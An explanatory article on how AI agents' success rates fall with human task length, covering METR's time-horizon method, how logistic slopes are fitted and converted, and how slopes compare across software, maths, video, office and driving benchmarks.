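# How steeply AI agents' success falls with task length in different domains

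## Success curves, horizons and slopes

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in steps. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and their success falls much more steeply in some kinds of work than in others. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compared nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Success fell sharply with task length in competitive programming, but hardly fell with video length in questions about videos.

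A success curve plots one agent's probability of success against human time, which is how long a task takes a person with the relevant skill. The horizontal axis shows human time on a scale where each equal step is a doubling, because the tasks range from seconds to days. The curve usually starts near 100% and falls towards zero. The agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter human time at which the curve crosses 80%. The slope describes how fast the curve drops between such points.

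Human time measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look fewer things up. So an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task after working alone for only a fraction of that time. METR also does not add short tasks together to make a long one, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

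### Timing the people

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, the first version of what is now the METR suite. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, and each takes an expert about eight hours.

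METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the HCAST tasks, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Its own staff did the very short tasks. In total, this took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours rather than the two and a half an ordinary mean would give. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal. A few people take much longer than the rest and would dominate an ordinary mean. For 21 HCAST tasks there was no successful timed attempt to use, so researchers estimated the time.

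David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that they used time instead of a direct rating of difficulty to factor out expertise and get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires. He thought counting actions directly would also be reasonable, but harder.

Discarding failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and on the longer tasks fewer than half of the attempts often succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to people, the human 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying for up to eight. They consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. Measured task length also depends heavily on who does the task. On a handful of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff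 who maintained the code.

This last kind of error distorts the slope less than the horizon. If every human time in a suite is too long by the same factor, the whole curve shifts sideways, which changes the horizon by that factor but leaves the slope the same. An error that varies with task length does change the slope. In a small check on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Kwa and colleagues found that four fixes with a nominal time of about 4 minutes took their contractors about 33, while two fixes with a nominal time of two hours took roughly as long as the annotators had estimated. Nominal times like these stretch the short end of the axis and make success appear to fall less steeply than it does.

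### Running the agents and fitting the curve

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times (METR now launches six runs per task). The model worked inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. Every run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the success threshold at human level, which for RE-Bench is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

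The fitting step borrows from the theory of exams. Item response theory estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together, from the answers alone. Kwa and colleagues instead fix each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of its human time, which leaves two numbers to estimate for each agent, a horizon and a slope. The curve that results is a logistic curve:

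log-odds of success = slope × log₂(50% horizon ÷ human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0 when the chance of success is 50%, 1.39 at 80%, −1.39 at 20% and 4.6 at 99%. The term log₂(50% horizon ÷ human time) is the number of doublings from the task's length to the horizon. It is 2 for a task a quarter as long as the horizon and −3 for one eight times as long. The slope is how much the log-odds fall each time the task's length doubles. The probability of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

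METR fits the curve by choosing the horizon and slope that make the observed successes and failures most likely. An agent's results on similar tasks tend to match, so METR gives each task in a family of *n* similar ones a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of sixteen therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To calculate the error bars, METR randomly resamples families, tasks and runs thousands of times and repeats the fit each time.

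### What a slope of 0.6 means

METR reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on its original suite, which means that each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.82. At the horizon those odds are 1 to 1, a 50% chance of success. The chance falls to 35% at twice the horizon, 23% at four times and 14% at eight times. It rises to 65% at half the horizon and 77% at a quarter.

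The percentage-point loss from each doubling of task length varies, which is the reason for working in log-odds. Success falls by 15 points over one doubling just past the horizon, but by fewer than 4 points between a thirty-second and a sixteenth of the horizon, where the agent rarely fails.

An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, or about a fifth of its length. This fits the 80% horizons Kwa and colleagues reported, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. A factor of four corresponds to a slope of 0.69 per doubling, and a factor of six to 0.54.

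The same arithmetic recovers a slope from any published pair of horizons. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to OpenAI's GPT-5, METR gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The ratio is 5.27, or 2.40 doublings, so the slope is 1.39 ÷ 2.40, or 0.58. Rounding the shorter horizon to 25 minutes gives 0.57, so the second decimal is unreliable. The successor's horizons, 2 hours 42 minutes and about 30 minutes, give a slope of 0.57. With a slope of 0.58, GPT-5 should succeed on about 85% of 17-minute tasks and about 24% of nine-hour ones.

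This calculation is exact up to rounding, because the 80% horizon is calculated from the fitted curve rather than measured separately. In a note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) points out that a two-parameter curve cannot fit success rates on short and long tasks separately. An agent that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a *shorter* 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the curve and make it cross 80% earlier. METR also warns against asking for 99% horizons, which would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no broken ones.

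### The enlarged suite

GPT-5's two horizons were measured on the original tasks. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Tasks of eight hours or more increased from 14 to 31. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 on the new suite, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the changes in horizon are within the old error bars, which for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes. Still, calculating a slope from one horizon in each version is unsafe. GPT-5's new 50% horizon of 214 minutes and old 80% horizon of 26 minutes would imply a slope of 0.46, which no fit produced.

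The suite is also weakest at its longest tasks. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest. By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models had few tasks left to fail. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Fitting a success curve requires failures on long tasks as much as successes on short ones. Without those failures, the curve for long tasks is mostly extrapolated from shorter ones.

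### Converting between units

Papers report slopes in different units, often without naming the unit. From here on, "slope" means the fall in log-odds per doubling of human time. Some papers report the fall per tenfold increase instead. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling is 1.99 per tenfold increase. Others use natural logarithms throughout and report the exponent of a log-logistic curve, in which the odds of failure grow as human time raised to that exponent. The exponent is the per-doubling slope divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so a slope of 0.6 becomes an exponent of 0.87.

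METR's publications use the letter β for both quantities, which makes them easy to confuse. Its cross-domain comparison equates a β of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds of failure per doubling of task length. Since e^0.25 is 1.28, β there is the change in log-odds per doubling. In a later post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as the 50% horizon times (1/4)^(1/β), which is correct only if β is the exponent. Putting a per-doubling slope of 0.6 into that formula gives an 80% horizon that is a tenth of the 50% horizon, when it should be a fifth.

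### Same horizon, different agents

Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of two hours, one with a slope of 0.3 and the other with a slope of 1.2. The formula gives these chances of success:

| Human time | Slope 0.3 | Slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 77% | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 8% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 1% |

The shallow agent's 80% horizon is about 5 minutes, and the steep agent's is about 54 minutes. The steep agent is far better for someone who wants to hand over half-hour jobs without checking them. The shallow agent is better for someone who has day-long problems and an easy way to recognise a correct answer, because it can try several times and about a third of its attempts will work. A headline horizon of two hours doesn't show this difference, and neither would a benchmark whose tasks all take about two hours, since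 both agents would score 50%.

### What flattens a measured slope

A fitted slope depends on more than how quickly tasks get harder with length. Several features of the data push it down.

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks far below the horizon, so a few careless failures there can make the fitted slope much shallower. METR tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The slope rose from about 0.4 to about 0.65. Other curve shapes react less strongly to such failures. Until March 2026, METR's fitting code also contained a penalty on steep slopes, left in by mistake, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The average slope of 0.6 and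 the GPT-5 figures both date from before the correction.

Errors in human time similarly flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. These errors place some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, so the curve is less steep than it would be with perfect timing.

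Tasks of the same length also vary in how hard they are for an agent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When an agent has a 50% chance of success at that length, the outcome therefore depends mostly on which task it gets and much less on luck in a given attempt, so running it again will often not help.

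Researchers disagree about how much this variety matters at 80%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, defines the horizon in two ways, one for a task of typical difficulty for its length and one for a task drawn at random at that length. The two definitions agree at 50% but differ by roughly a factor of ten at 80%, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. In the discussion below the post, one of METR's researchers compared the 80% horizons for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5: about 110 minutes for a typical task, 5 minutes for a random one, and 42 minutes from METR's own fit. He argued that METR's curve is closer in kind to the random-task definition, since it pools all attempts at a given length. But a statistician who works with METR built a similar model of random tasks and got 80%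 horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted noise in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The dispute seems unsettled, so 80% horizons deserve more caution than 50% ones.

Slope estimates for single agents are even less reliable. When METR fitted one shared slope to all agents, the fit predicted results on held-out task families better than any of the alternatives, including the standard fit with a separate slope for each agent. The horizons from that fit imply a shared slope of about 0.58. Much of the apparent difference in slope between agents on the METR suite is therefore probably noise, and an average over many agents is safer to compare with slopes from other domains.

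## Estimating slopes from published benchmark scores

Timing people on hundreds of new tasks is expensive, so Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng based METR's cross-domain comparison almost entirely on results others had already published. They used nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take humans. They compared these with METR's own suite and a record of Tesla's self-driving software.

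### Where the human times come from

For most of these benchmarks, nobody had timed people on every task, and the substitutes vary a lot in quality. For LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming problems, Kwa used the approximate median times he had taken on practice problems while preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. He assumed that times within each band were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from half the median to double it. For MATH, a collection of contest problems, he built a small app and timed himself until he had four examples at each of five difficulty levels. He got 24 of 28 right.

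Mock AIME imitates an American school competition that gives students three hours for 15 questions. Kwa, who had sat the real exam four times, estimated how long a test-taker should allow for each question. He assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives a range of roughly 5 to 24 minutes.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Source of human times | Lengths or bands | Slope |
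|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR suite | Software and research | Timed attempts, some estimates | 1 second to 30 hours | Measured |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software bugs | Annotators' estimates | Under 15 minutes to over 4 hours | Measured |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's rule of thumb | 4 to 80 minutes | Measured |
| Mock AIME | Contest maths | Estimated exam timing | 5 to 24 minutes, before correction | Measured |
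| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science questions | Mean of two experts' times | Narrow range | Measured |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video | Under 2 minutes to 1 hour | Measured, then excluded |
| MATH | Contest maths | Kwa's own timings | Five difficulty levels | Assumed |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | Length of demonstrations | Median about 2 minutes | Assumed |
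| WebArena | Web browsing | Recordings of people | — | Assumed |
| RLBench | Robot manipulation | Length of demonstrations | 18 tasks | Assumed |
| Tesla driving | Driving on public roads | Distance at assumed speeds | — | None fitted |

A measured slope comes from agents' results at several task lengths. An assumed slope is one that METR borrowed from its own suite because it had only an overall score for the benchmark. The last column is based partly on METR's list of future experiments. The first item on that list is to get task-level results for OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench and test how strongly length and difficulty are correlated there, which implies that METR had no such results when it estimated horizons for those benchmarks.

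Even a measured slope may depend on guesses about how long tasks take humans. Suppose an agent solves 90% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems and 20% of the hard ones, so its log-odds of success fall by 3.58. If hard problems take five times as long as easy ones, as Kwa assumed, that drop occurs over 2.3 doublings of task length and the slope is about 1.5 per doubling. If they take ten times as long, the same results give a slope of about 1.1.

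Random errors in human time also flatten the slope more when a benchmark's tasks are all of similar length. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the standard deviation of a researcher's guess is about 1.5 doublings. The METR suite covers nearly 17 doublings, so errors of that size barely change the order of its tasks. In linear regression, such errors multiply the slope by the share of the variance in measured length that is real, and a logistic fit behaves roughly the same way. If every time in the METR suite were a guess, a true slope of 0.6 would come out at about 0.55. On a benchmark covering only four doublings, such as 5 to 80 minutes, it would come out at about 0.22. A shallow slope on a narrow benchmark like GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

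*BRIDGE* (2026) works around the shortage of human timings by inferring task lengths from the agents' own results. On its estimates, leading models have a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes. This ratio implies a slope of roughly 0.87. But the method assigns long times to tasks that models often fail, so success falls with length partly because of how the lengths are estimated. The method can therefore supply a horizon where nobody has timed people, but it can't provide independent evidence about the slope.

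### Correcting for guesses and for human failures

An agent that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. The original METR model ignored this, because only some of its very short tasks were multiple choice and the effect was confined to GPT-2 and GPT-3. For the wider comparison, METR added a chance level to the success curve: one divided by the number of options for a multiple-choice question, 1/1000 for AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and zero for other free-response questions. In the standard form of this correction, from item response theory:

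probability of success = chance level + (1 − chance level) × logistic curve

Without a correction for guessing, slopes would look too shallow. Suppose an agent can solve 90% of short questions and 10% of long ones, and guesses at random among four options on the rest. It would score 92.5% on the short questions and 32.5% on the long ones, and a slope calculated directly from those scores would be about a quarter too small.

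METR also adjusted for how often people fail. It divided the average human time by the share of people who succeed, so a 10-minute task that half of people can do counts as a 20-minute task. The result is the expected total time if randomly chosen people attempt the task one after another until one succeeds.

On OSWorld, METR had only one human success rate, 72.36%, so it lengthened every task by the same factor of 1.38, which leaves the slope unchanged. On Mock AIME, it estimated a separate rate for each question, from 98% on the first to 10% on the last. The longest question therefore grows from 24 minutes to almost four hours, while the shortest stays at about five minutes. This widens the range of lengths from 2.3 doublings to 5.6, so the same fall in agents' success is spread over more doublings. Without the correction, the slope on contest maths would be over twice as steep.

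Those success rates are for someone who scores around 10 out of 15, which Kwa estimates is about the top 250 in the United States. He chose that level to roughly match the human reference groups for the other benchmarks. The estimated task lengths would be shorter if they were based on the very best contestants.

METR didn't apply this adjustment to its own suite because many people failed there for reasons that don't apply to models. People failed more often on the longer tasks, so the adjustment would have stretched the long end of the scale and made METR's slope shallower too. In a later note on the method's limits, METR describes a milder option of treating a failed attempt of *X* hours as evidence that the task takes longer than *X* hours. This would also increase the estimated task lengths. The maths and software slopes therefore follow different conventions, which could explain part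 of any gap between them.

### When results come broken down by length

When agents' scores are available for individual tasks or difficulty bands, METR fits both the horizon and the slope by maximum likelihood, as it does on its own suite.

When a benchmark groups tasks into difficulty bands, the predicted score for each band is the average of the success rates the curve gives across that band's task lengths. An easy LiveCodeBench problem, for example, might take anything from 4 to 16 minutes. Two bands would be enough to determine the horizon and slope. LiveCodeBench has three, which leaves only one extra result for checking whether the curve is the right shape.

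*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI on office work, states that METR did not report the shapes of its curves across benchmarks. METR did chart each agent's fitted slope on several benchmarks, but it gave few of the slopes as numbers. Weak and strong agents had similar slopes on METR's own suite, on LiveCodeBench and on Mock AIME. On GPQA Diamond and Video-MME, the slope became shallower as agents improved, until the best ones did hardly worse on long tasks than on short ones. An average slope for either of these benchmarks would therefore depend on which agents were included.

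### When there is only an overall score

Many leaderboards list a single percentage for each agent. One number can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR assumes a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite. It then tries different horizons until the predicted average score matches the real one. Only one horizon fits, because a longer horizon always means a higher predicted score.

The estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed slope. If every task on a benchmark takes two minutes and an agent scores 30%, its log-odds of success are −0.85. At a slope of 0.6, the agent is 1.41 doublings short of a two-minute horizon, so its 50% horizon is 45 seconds. At a slope of 1.2 the horizon would be 74 seconds, and at 0.25 it would be 11 seconds. The table includes two other scores for comparison.

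| Slope | Horizon at a score of 30% | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 seconds | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 0.6 | 45 seconds | 2 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 1.2 | 74 seconds | 2 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

If the agent scores 50%, the slope doesn't affect the estimated horizon. The further the score is from 50%, the more a wrong slope distorts the estimate, in opposite directions for scores below and above 50%. METR similarly warns that the errors can be large when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length. If an agent's score rises from 30% to 70%, its estimated horizon grows about 110-fold at a slope of 0.25, about sevenfold at 0.6 and under threefold at 1.2.

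OSWorld is close to this example. People completed about 73% of its tasks and took a median of about 112 seconds, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*. METR calls its OSWorld estimate highly uncertain because there is no measured slope.

There are good reasons to doubt that 0.6 applies to other work. METR's slopes range from much steeper on LiveCodeBench to much shallower on Video-MME. Mertens and colleagues found that slopes differ so much between job families that they don't think the relationship between success and task length carries over from one family to another. Even within METR's suite, 0.6 is an average over all task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the 228 tasks of the enlarged suite with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI barely increases between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but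 elsewhere rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. A slope of 0.6 could therefore be wrong for a benchmark whose tasks mostly take between about 2 and 30 minutes, even if they are the same kind of software tasks as METR's.

METR notes that when two benchmarks cover the same domain, such as MATH and AIME, their overall scores could give a rough slope. An agent's scores on the two would be two points on one curve. But the benchmarks differ in more than task length, and this calculation would attribute the entire difference in scores to length.

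### How well the borrowed slope performs

METR tested the shortcut on some benchmarks with detailed results, using only their overall scores. On METR's own suite, the approximate horizons were within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%. Most of the gap came from leaving out the weights for task families. The suite is a fairly easy test, because 0.6 is its average slope.

The shortcut was less accurate for LiveCodeBench. The benchmark's true slope is well above 0.6, so the shortcut exaggerated the best models' horizons and made progress look faster than it was. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highly overall, so the shortcut estimated a large increase in horizon when the real increase was modest. This matches the right-hand column of the table above.

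METR's account of GPQA Diamond is puzzling. It compared horizons calculated from detailed results with approximate ones based on overall scores on similar benchmarks, and wrote that the approximate trend was again steeper because strong agents have lower slopes. It called LiveCodeBench "the opposite". But if the true slope is below 0.6, a high score should mean a longer horizon than the shortcut gives, so the approximate trend should be shallower. Either METR's sentence contains a slip or something else caused the difference, such as the separate data sources. For AIME, where the approximate trend was also steeper, METR suspects that results for early 2024 models were missing.

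These checks test the method where the true slope is known but the method ignores it, so they don't measure how far off the estimates are for OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench. The RLBench estimate is the most doubtful, because METR applied a slope from software work to robots and used the length of the demonstrations as human time.

### Leaving out benchmarks with shallow slopes

METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, tasks would have to get about 2,000 times longer for success to fall from 80% to 20%, and most of the benchmarks cover a much narrower range of task lengths. The 50% horizon would then often lie well outside that range and depend almost entirely on extrapolation.

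Nguyen and Fithian explain that when human time hardly predicts success, two agents can have very different horizons even though their success rates differ little at any task length. At a slope of 0.1, raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 57% at its horizon, and by about as much at nearby lengths, would make the horizon about seven times longer. At a slope of 0.6, the same improvement would make it 1.4 times longer. It is therefore reasonable to leave benchmarks with very shallow slopes out of a chart of horizons.

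The rule biases the remaining benchmarks towards steep curves because it removes shallow ones. METR left Video-MME out of the main chart for this reason. It also dropped some models with slopes below 0.25 from benchmarks it kept, including strong models on GPQA Diamond.

The rule also cannot exclude a benchmark whose slope nobody has measured. OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench passed automatically because METR had assigned them a slope of 0.6. If success on one of them hardly depends on task length, its horizon still appears in the results and looks as meaningful as the others.

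It is unclear how many kinds of work would fail the test, but office work probably would. Mertens and colleagues fitted success curves for 22 families of jobs, and the steepest had a slope of only 0.12 per doubling. These slopes pool many models, whereas METR applies its rule to each model separately, but the slopes they fitted for single models were mostly no steeper. A comparison of slopes across domains should therefore include the benchmarks that METR left out. METR published its results on those benchmarks, so the bias affects the chart of horizons more than the underlying evidence.

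Some exclusions may also reflect a poor measure of human time. When Kwa posted a preliminary version, *Cross-domain time horizon*, a reader objected to using video length as human time for Video-MME. The reader guessed that a practised person would take 5 to 10 minutes to skip through an hour-long video to the relevant part. If people watch one-minute videos in full, a 60-fold range of video lengths might be only a 5- to 10-fold range of human times, and the same fall in success would give a slope about twice as steep per doubling. Kwa agreed, and the final version includes a warning that video length may be inaccurate.

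### Driving

METR needed a different method for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software because driving has no separate tasks with separate scores. Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two apps, records how far cars travel between disengagements, when the software stops driving and a person takes over. METR discarded software versions with few city or highway miles and weighted city and highway miles equally. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in the city and 60 on the highway. Driving for an hour without a disengagement counts as success on a one-hour task.

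To get a horizon from the average time between disengagements, METR assumed that the software is equally likely to fail in every minute. This is the constant-hazard model. If the average gap is *k* minutes, the chance of lasting *t* minutes is:

probability of success = e^(−*t*/*k*)

The success rate falls to 50% at *k* × ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. Suppose a version averages 100 miles between disengagements. If it drives equal miles at each speed, 100 miles take 150 minutes, so *k* is 150 minutes and the 50% horizon is 104 minutes.

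The formula also fixes the rest of the curve. Success falls to 80% at 0.22*k*, or 33 minutes in this example. The 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every version of the software, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.85 between those two points. That slope follows from the assumption alone, so it is not evidence of how Tesla's failures are spread over a journey.

The average gap between disengagements can't show whether a car fails at a constant rate, because different patterns of failure can produce the same average. One car might fail at random throughout its journeys, while another might often fail in the first few minutes, at difficult junctions near home, and then drive for hours. The second car would do worse on short trips and better on long ones. Testing for a constant rate would require the length of each gap, to see whether the gaps follow an exponential distribution.

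METR considers the missing slope less serious for driving than for other domains, since the average time between failures is already a useful measure. It is more concerned about the use of Tesla's data. Drivers may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well, which would make it look more reliable, but Waymo's driverless cars are probably far ahead of Tesla's. Kwa told readers of the preliminary version that he would have liked to use Waymo's data, but that the company publishes crashes and injuries, not disengagements. He had seen claims of one disengagement every 17,000 miles but didn't trust them without a precise definition.

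## Software engineering and competitive programming

Researchers have measured how success falls with task length most thoroughly in software, where METR's suite runs from single decisions to projects of a day or more. The original GPT-4 succeeded on 98% of the suite's single-step tasks but only 23% of the longer HCAST tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about two years later, scored 100% and 58%. Kwa and colleagues found that average success across models falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need for a task, and that this time accounts for about 80% of the variation.

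The line has one visible break, where success drops abruptly between the single-step tasks and the HCAST tasks. There is little data in between because the single-step tasks mostly take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take over 4 minutes. The single-step tasks have little influence on the result, though. When METR left them out, its horizons changed by less than 10%, which would move a slope of 0.6 by less than 0.1.

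METR's slope is probably a little too steep because the human times include overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If half of a ten-minute task is overhead, only five minutes are work, while an eight-hour task is almost all work. Counting only the work would put the two tasks 6.6 doublings apart instead of 5.6, and would reduce a slope of 0.6 to 0.5.

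Long tasks in the suite also tend to be messier. Kwa and colleagues checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 complications, such as a limited resource, an unfamiliar situation or no way to verify an answer partway through. On HCAST, each extra complication lowered success by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from task length, so some of the fall that METR attributes to length is due to messiness. The mix of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks also changes with length, so the slope of 0.6 does not reflect software tasks alone.

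### Weak and strong models

METR found that weak and strong models have similar slopes on its suite. Horizon ratios that a reader posted below *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* allow a check of this, subject to some rounding error. The first GPT-4's 50% horizon is 5.54 times as long as its 80% horizon, which implies a slope of 0.56. GPT-5's ratio is 5.18, which implies a slope of 0.58. In the original measurements, listed in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 25 times as long as GPT-4's, so the curve moved more than four doublings to the right with almost no change in slope. Across 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the ratios imply slopes between 0.50 and 0.77, and only GPT-3.5's is above 0.67.

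Some models from other developers have shallower slopes: 0.49 for xAI's Grok 4, 0.45 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. According to the post, slopes are getting shallower over time. That trend was barely significant for OpenAI's models and became significant for all developers together only when Claude Opus 4.5 was included. The reader who listed the ratios saw no consistent trend. METR's finding that one shared slope predicts held-out tasks best also counts against a trend.

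Claude Opus 4.5's success rate doesn't fall smoothly as tasks get longer. According to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, it succeeded on a quarter of the tasks that take 2 to 4 hours and about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. A logistic curve can't fall and then rise again, so results like these make the fitted curve flatter.

Errors in the human times may explain some of the remaining differences. METR estimated their effect by adding more random error to the times, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this shortened the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and lengthened the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 76. The slope implied by these horizons rises from 0.41 to 0.54, or to 0.58 if only METR's private tasks are counted. METR considers the correction very uncertain,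 but it brings the model's outlying slope close to the usual value.

### Is LiveCodeBench really steeper?

LiveCodeBench consists mostly of problems from the programming sites LeetCode and AtCoder. METR found that success falls much more steeply with task length on LiveCodeBench than on its own suite. It shows the slope only in a chart, but readers can calculate a figure for it from METR's defence of the result. By Kwa's rule of thumb, hard problems take 40 minutes and easy ones 8, a ratio of five. METR argues that hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones for the two slopes to be equal, which it thinks unlikely.

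Agents' scores on easy and hard problems determine the total fall in log-odds between them, whatever the human times are. If hard problems take humans 40 times as long as easy ones, the difference is 5.3 doublings, so at a slope of 0.6 the log-odds would fall by 3.2. An agent that solved 83% of the easy problems would then solve 17% of the hard ones. If hard problems take only five times as long, the same fall takes place over 2.3 doublings, and the slope is about 1.4.

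| Time for a hard problem ÷ time for an easy one | Slope on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 0.6 |

METR is probably right about solving times. If an easy problem takes 8 minutes, a ratio of 40 would mean a hard one takes over five hours, much longer than a job interview or most programming contests. METR warns that its times may be wrong if recent versions of the benchmark include more problems from Codeforces, a site with much harder problems. But Kwa's ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of eight to remove the difference.

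The argument is weaker if human failures are taken into account. METR's correction for these failures increased the ratio between the lengths of the longest and shortest Mock AIME questions from five to almost 50, but METR didn't apply it to LiveCodeBench. If people fail hard programming problems as often as they fail the hardest AIME questions, the same correction would cut LiveCodeBench's slope from 1.4 to just under 0.6.

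A fair comparison would also correct METR's suite for human failures. METR's fitted curve for people has a slope of 0.38 and a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, so people's success falls from about 78% on ten-minute tasks to 22% on 16-hour ones. Correcting for this would lower METR's slope over that range from 0.6 to just under 0.5, bringing the two slopes close together. This calculation uses failure rates from a maths exam, so it doesn't show that the slopes are equal, but the difference could come largely from how METR treats human failures.

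LiveCodeBench also sorts its problems by difficulty, and Kwa later assigned a time to each difficulty label. A problem can be hard because its short solution is difficult to find. Sorting by difficulty puts such problems in the hardest band. If they were sorted by time, they might land in the middle, and success would fall less from one band to the next. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length. The figure of 1.4 therefore describes the effect of difficulty labels better than the effect of human time.

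### SWE-bench Verified by time band

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues, mostly bugs, from 12 popular Python projects. Its tasks are sorted by annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives results by time band for 88 combinations of model and scaffold. The models shown here all used the same simple scaffold, which gives them only a command line. The slopes below are calculated from the first and last bands shown, using Kwa and colleagues' typical times of 3.9 minutes and 2 hours.

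| Model | All tasks | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 97% | 95% | 98% | About 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 93% | 88% | 74% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 92% | 81% | 50% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 90% | 75% | 43% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 84% | 65% | 26% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 73% | 48% | 14% | 0.57 |
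| Grok 4 Fast | 45% | 66% | 37% | 7% | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34% | 46% | 28% | 14% | 0.33 |

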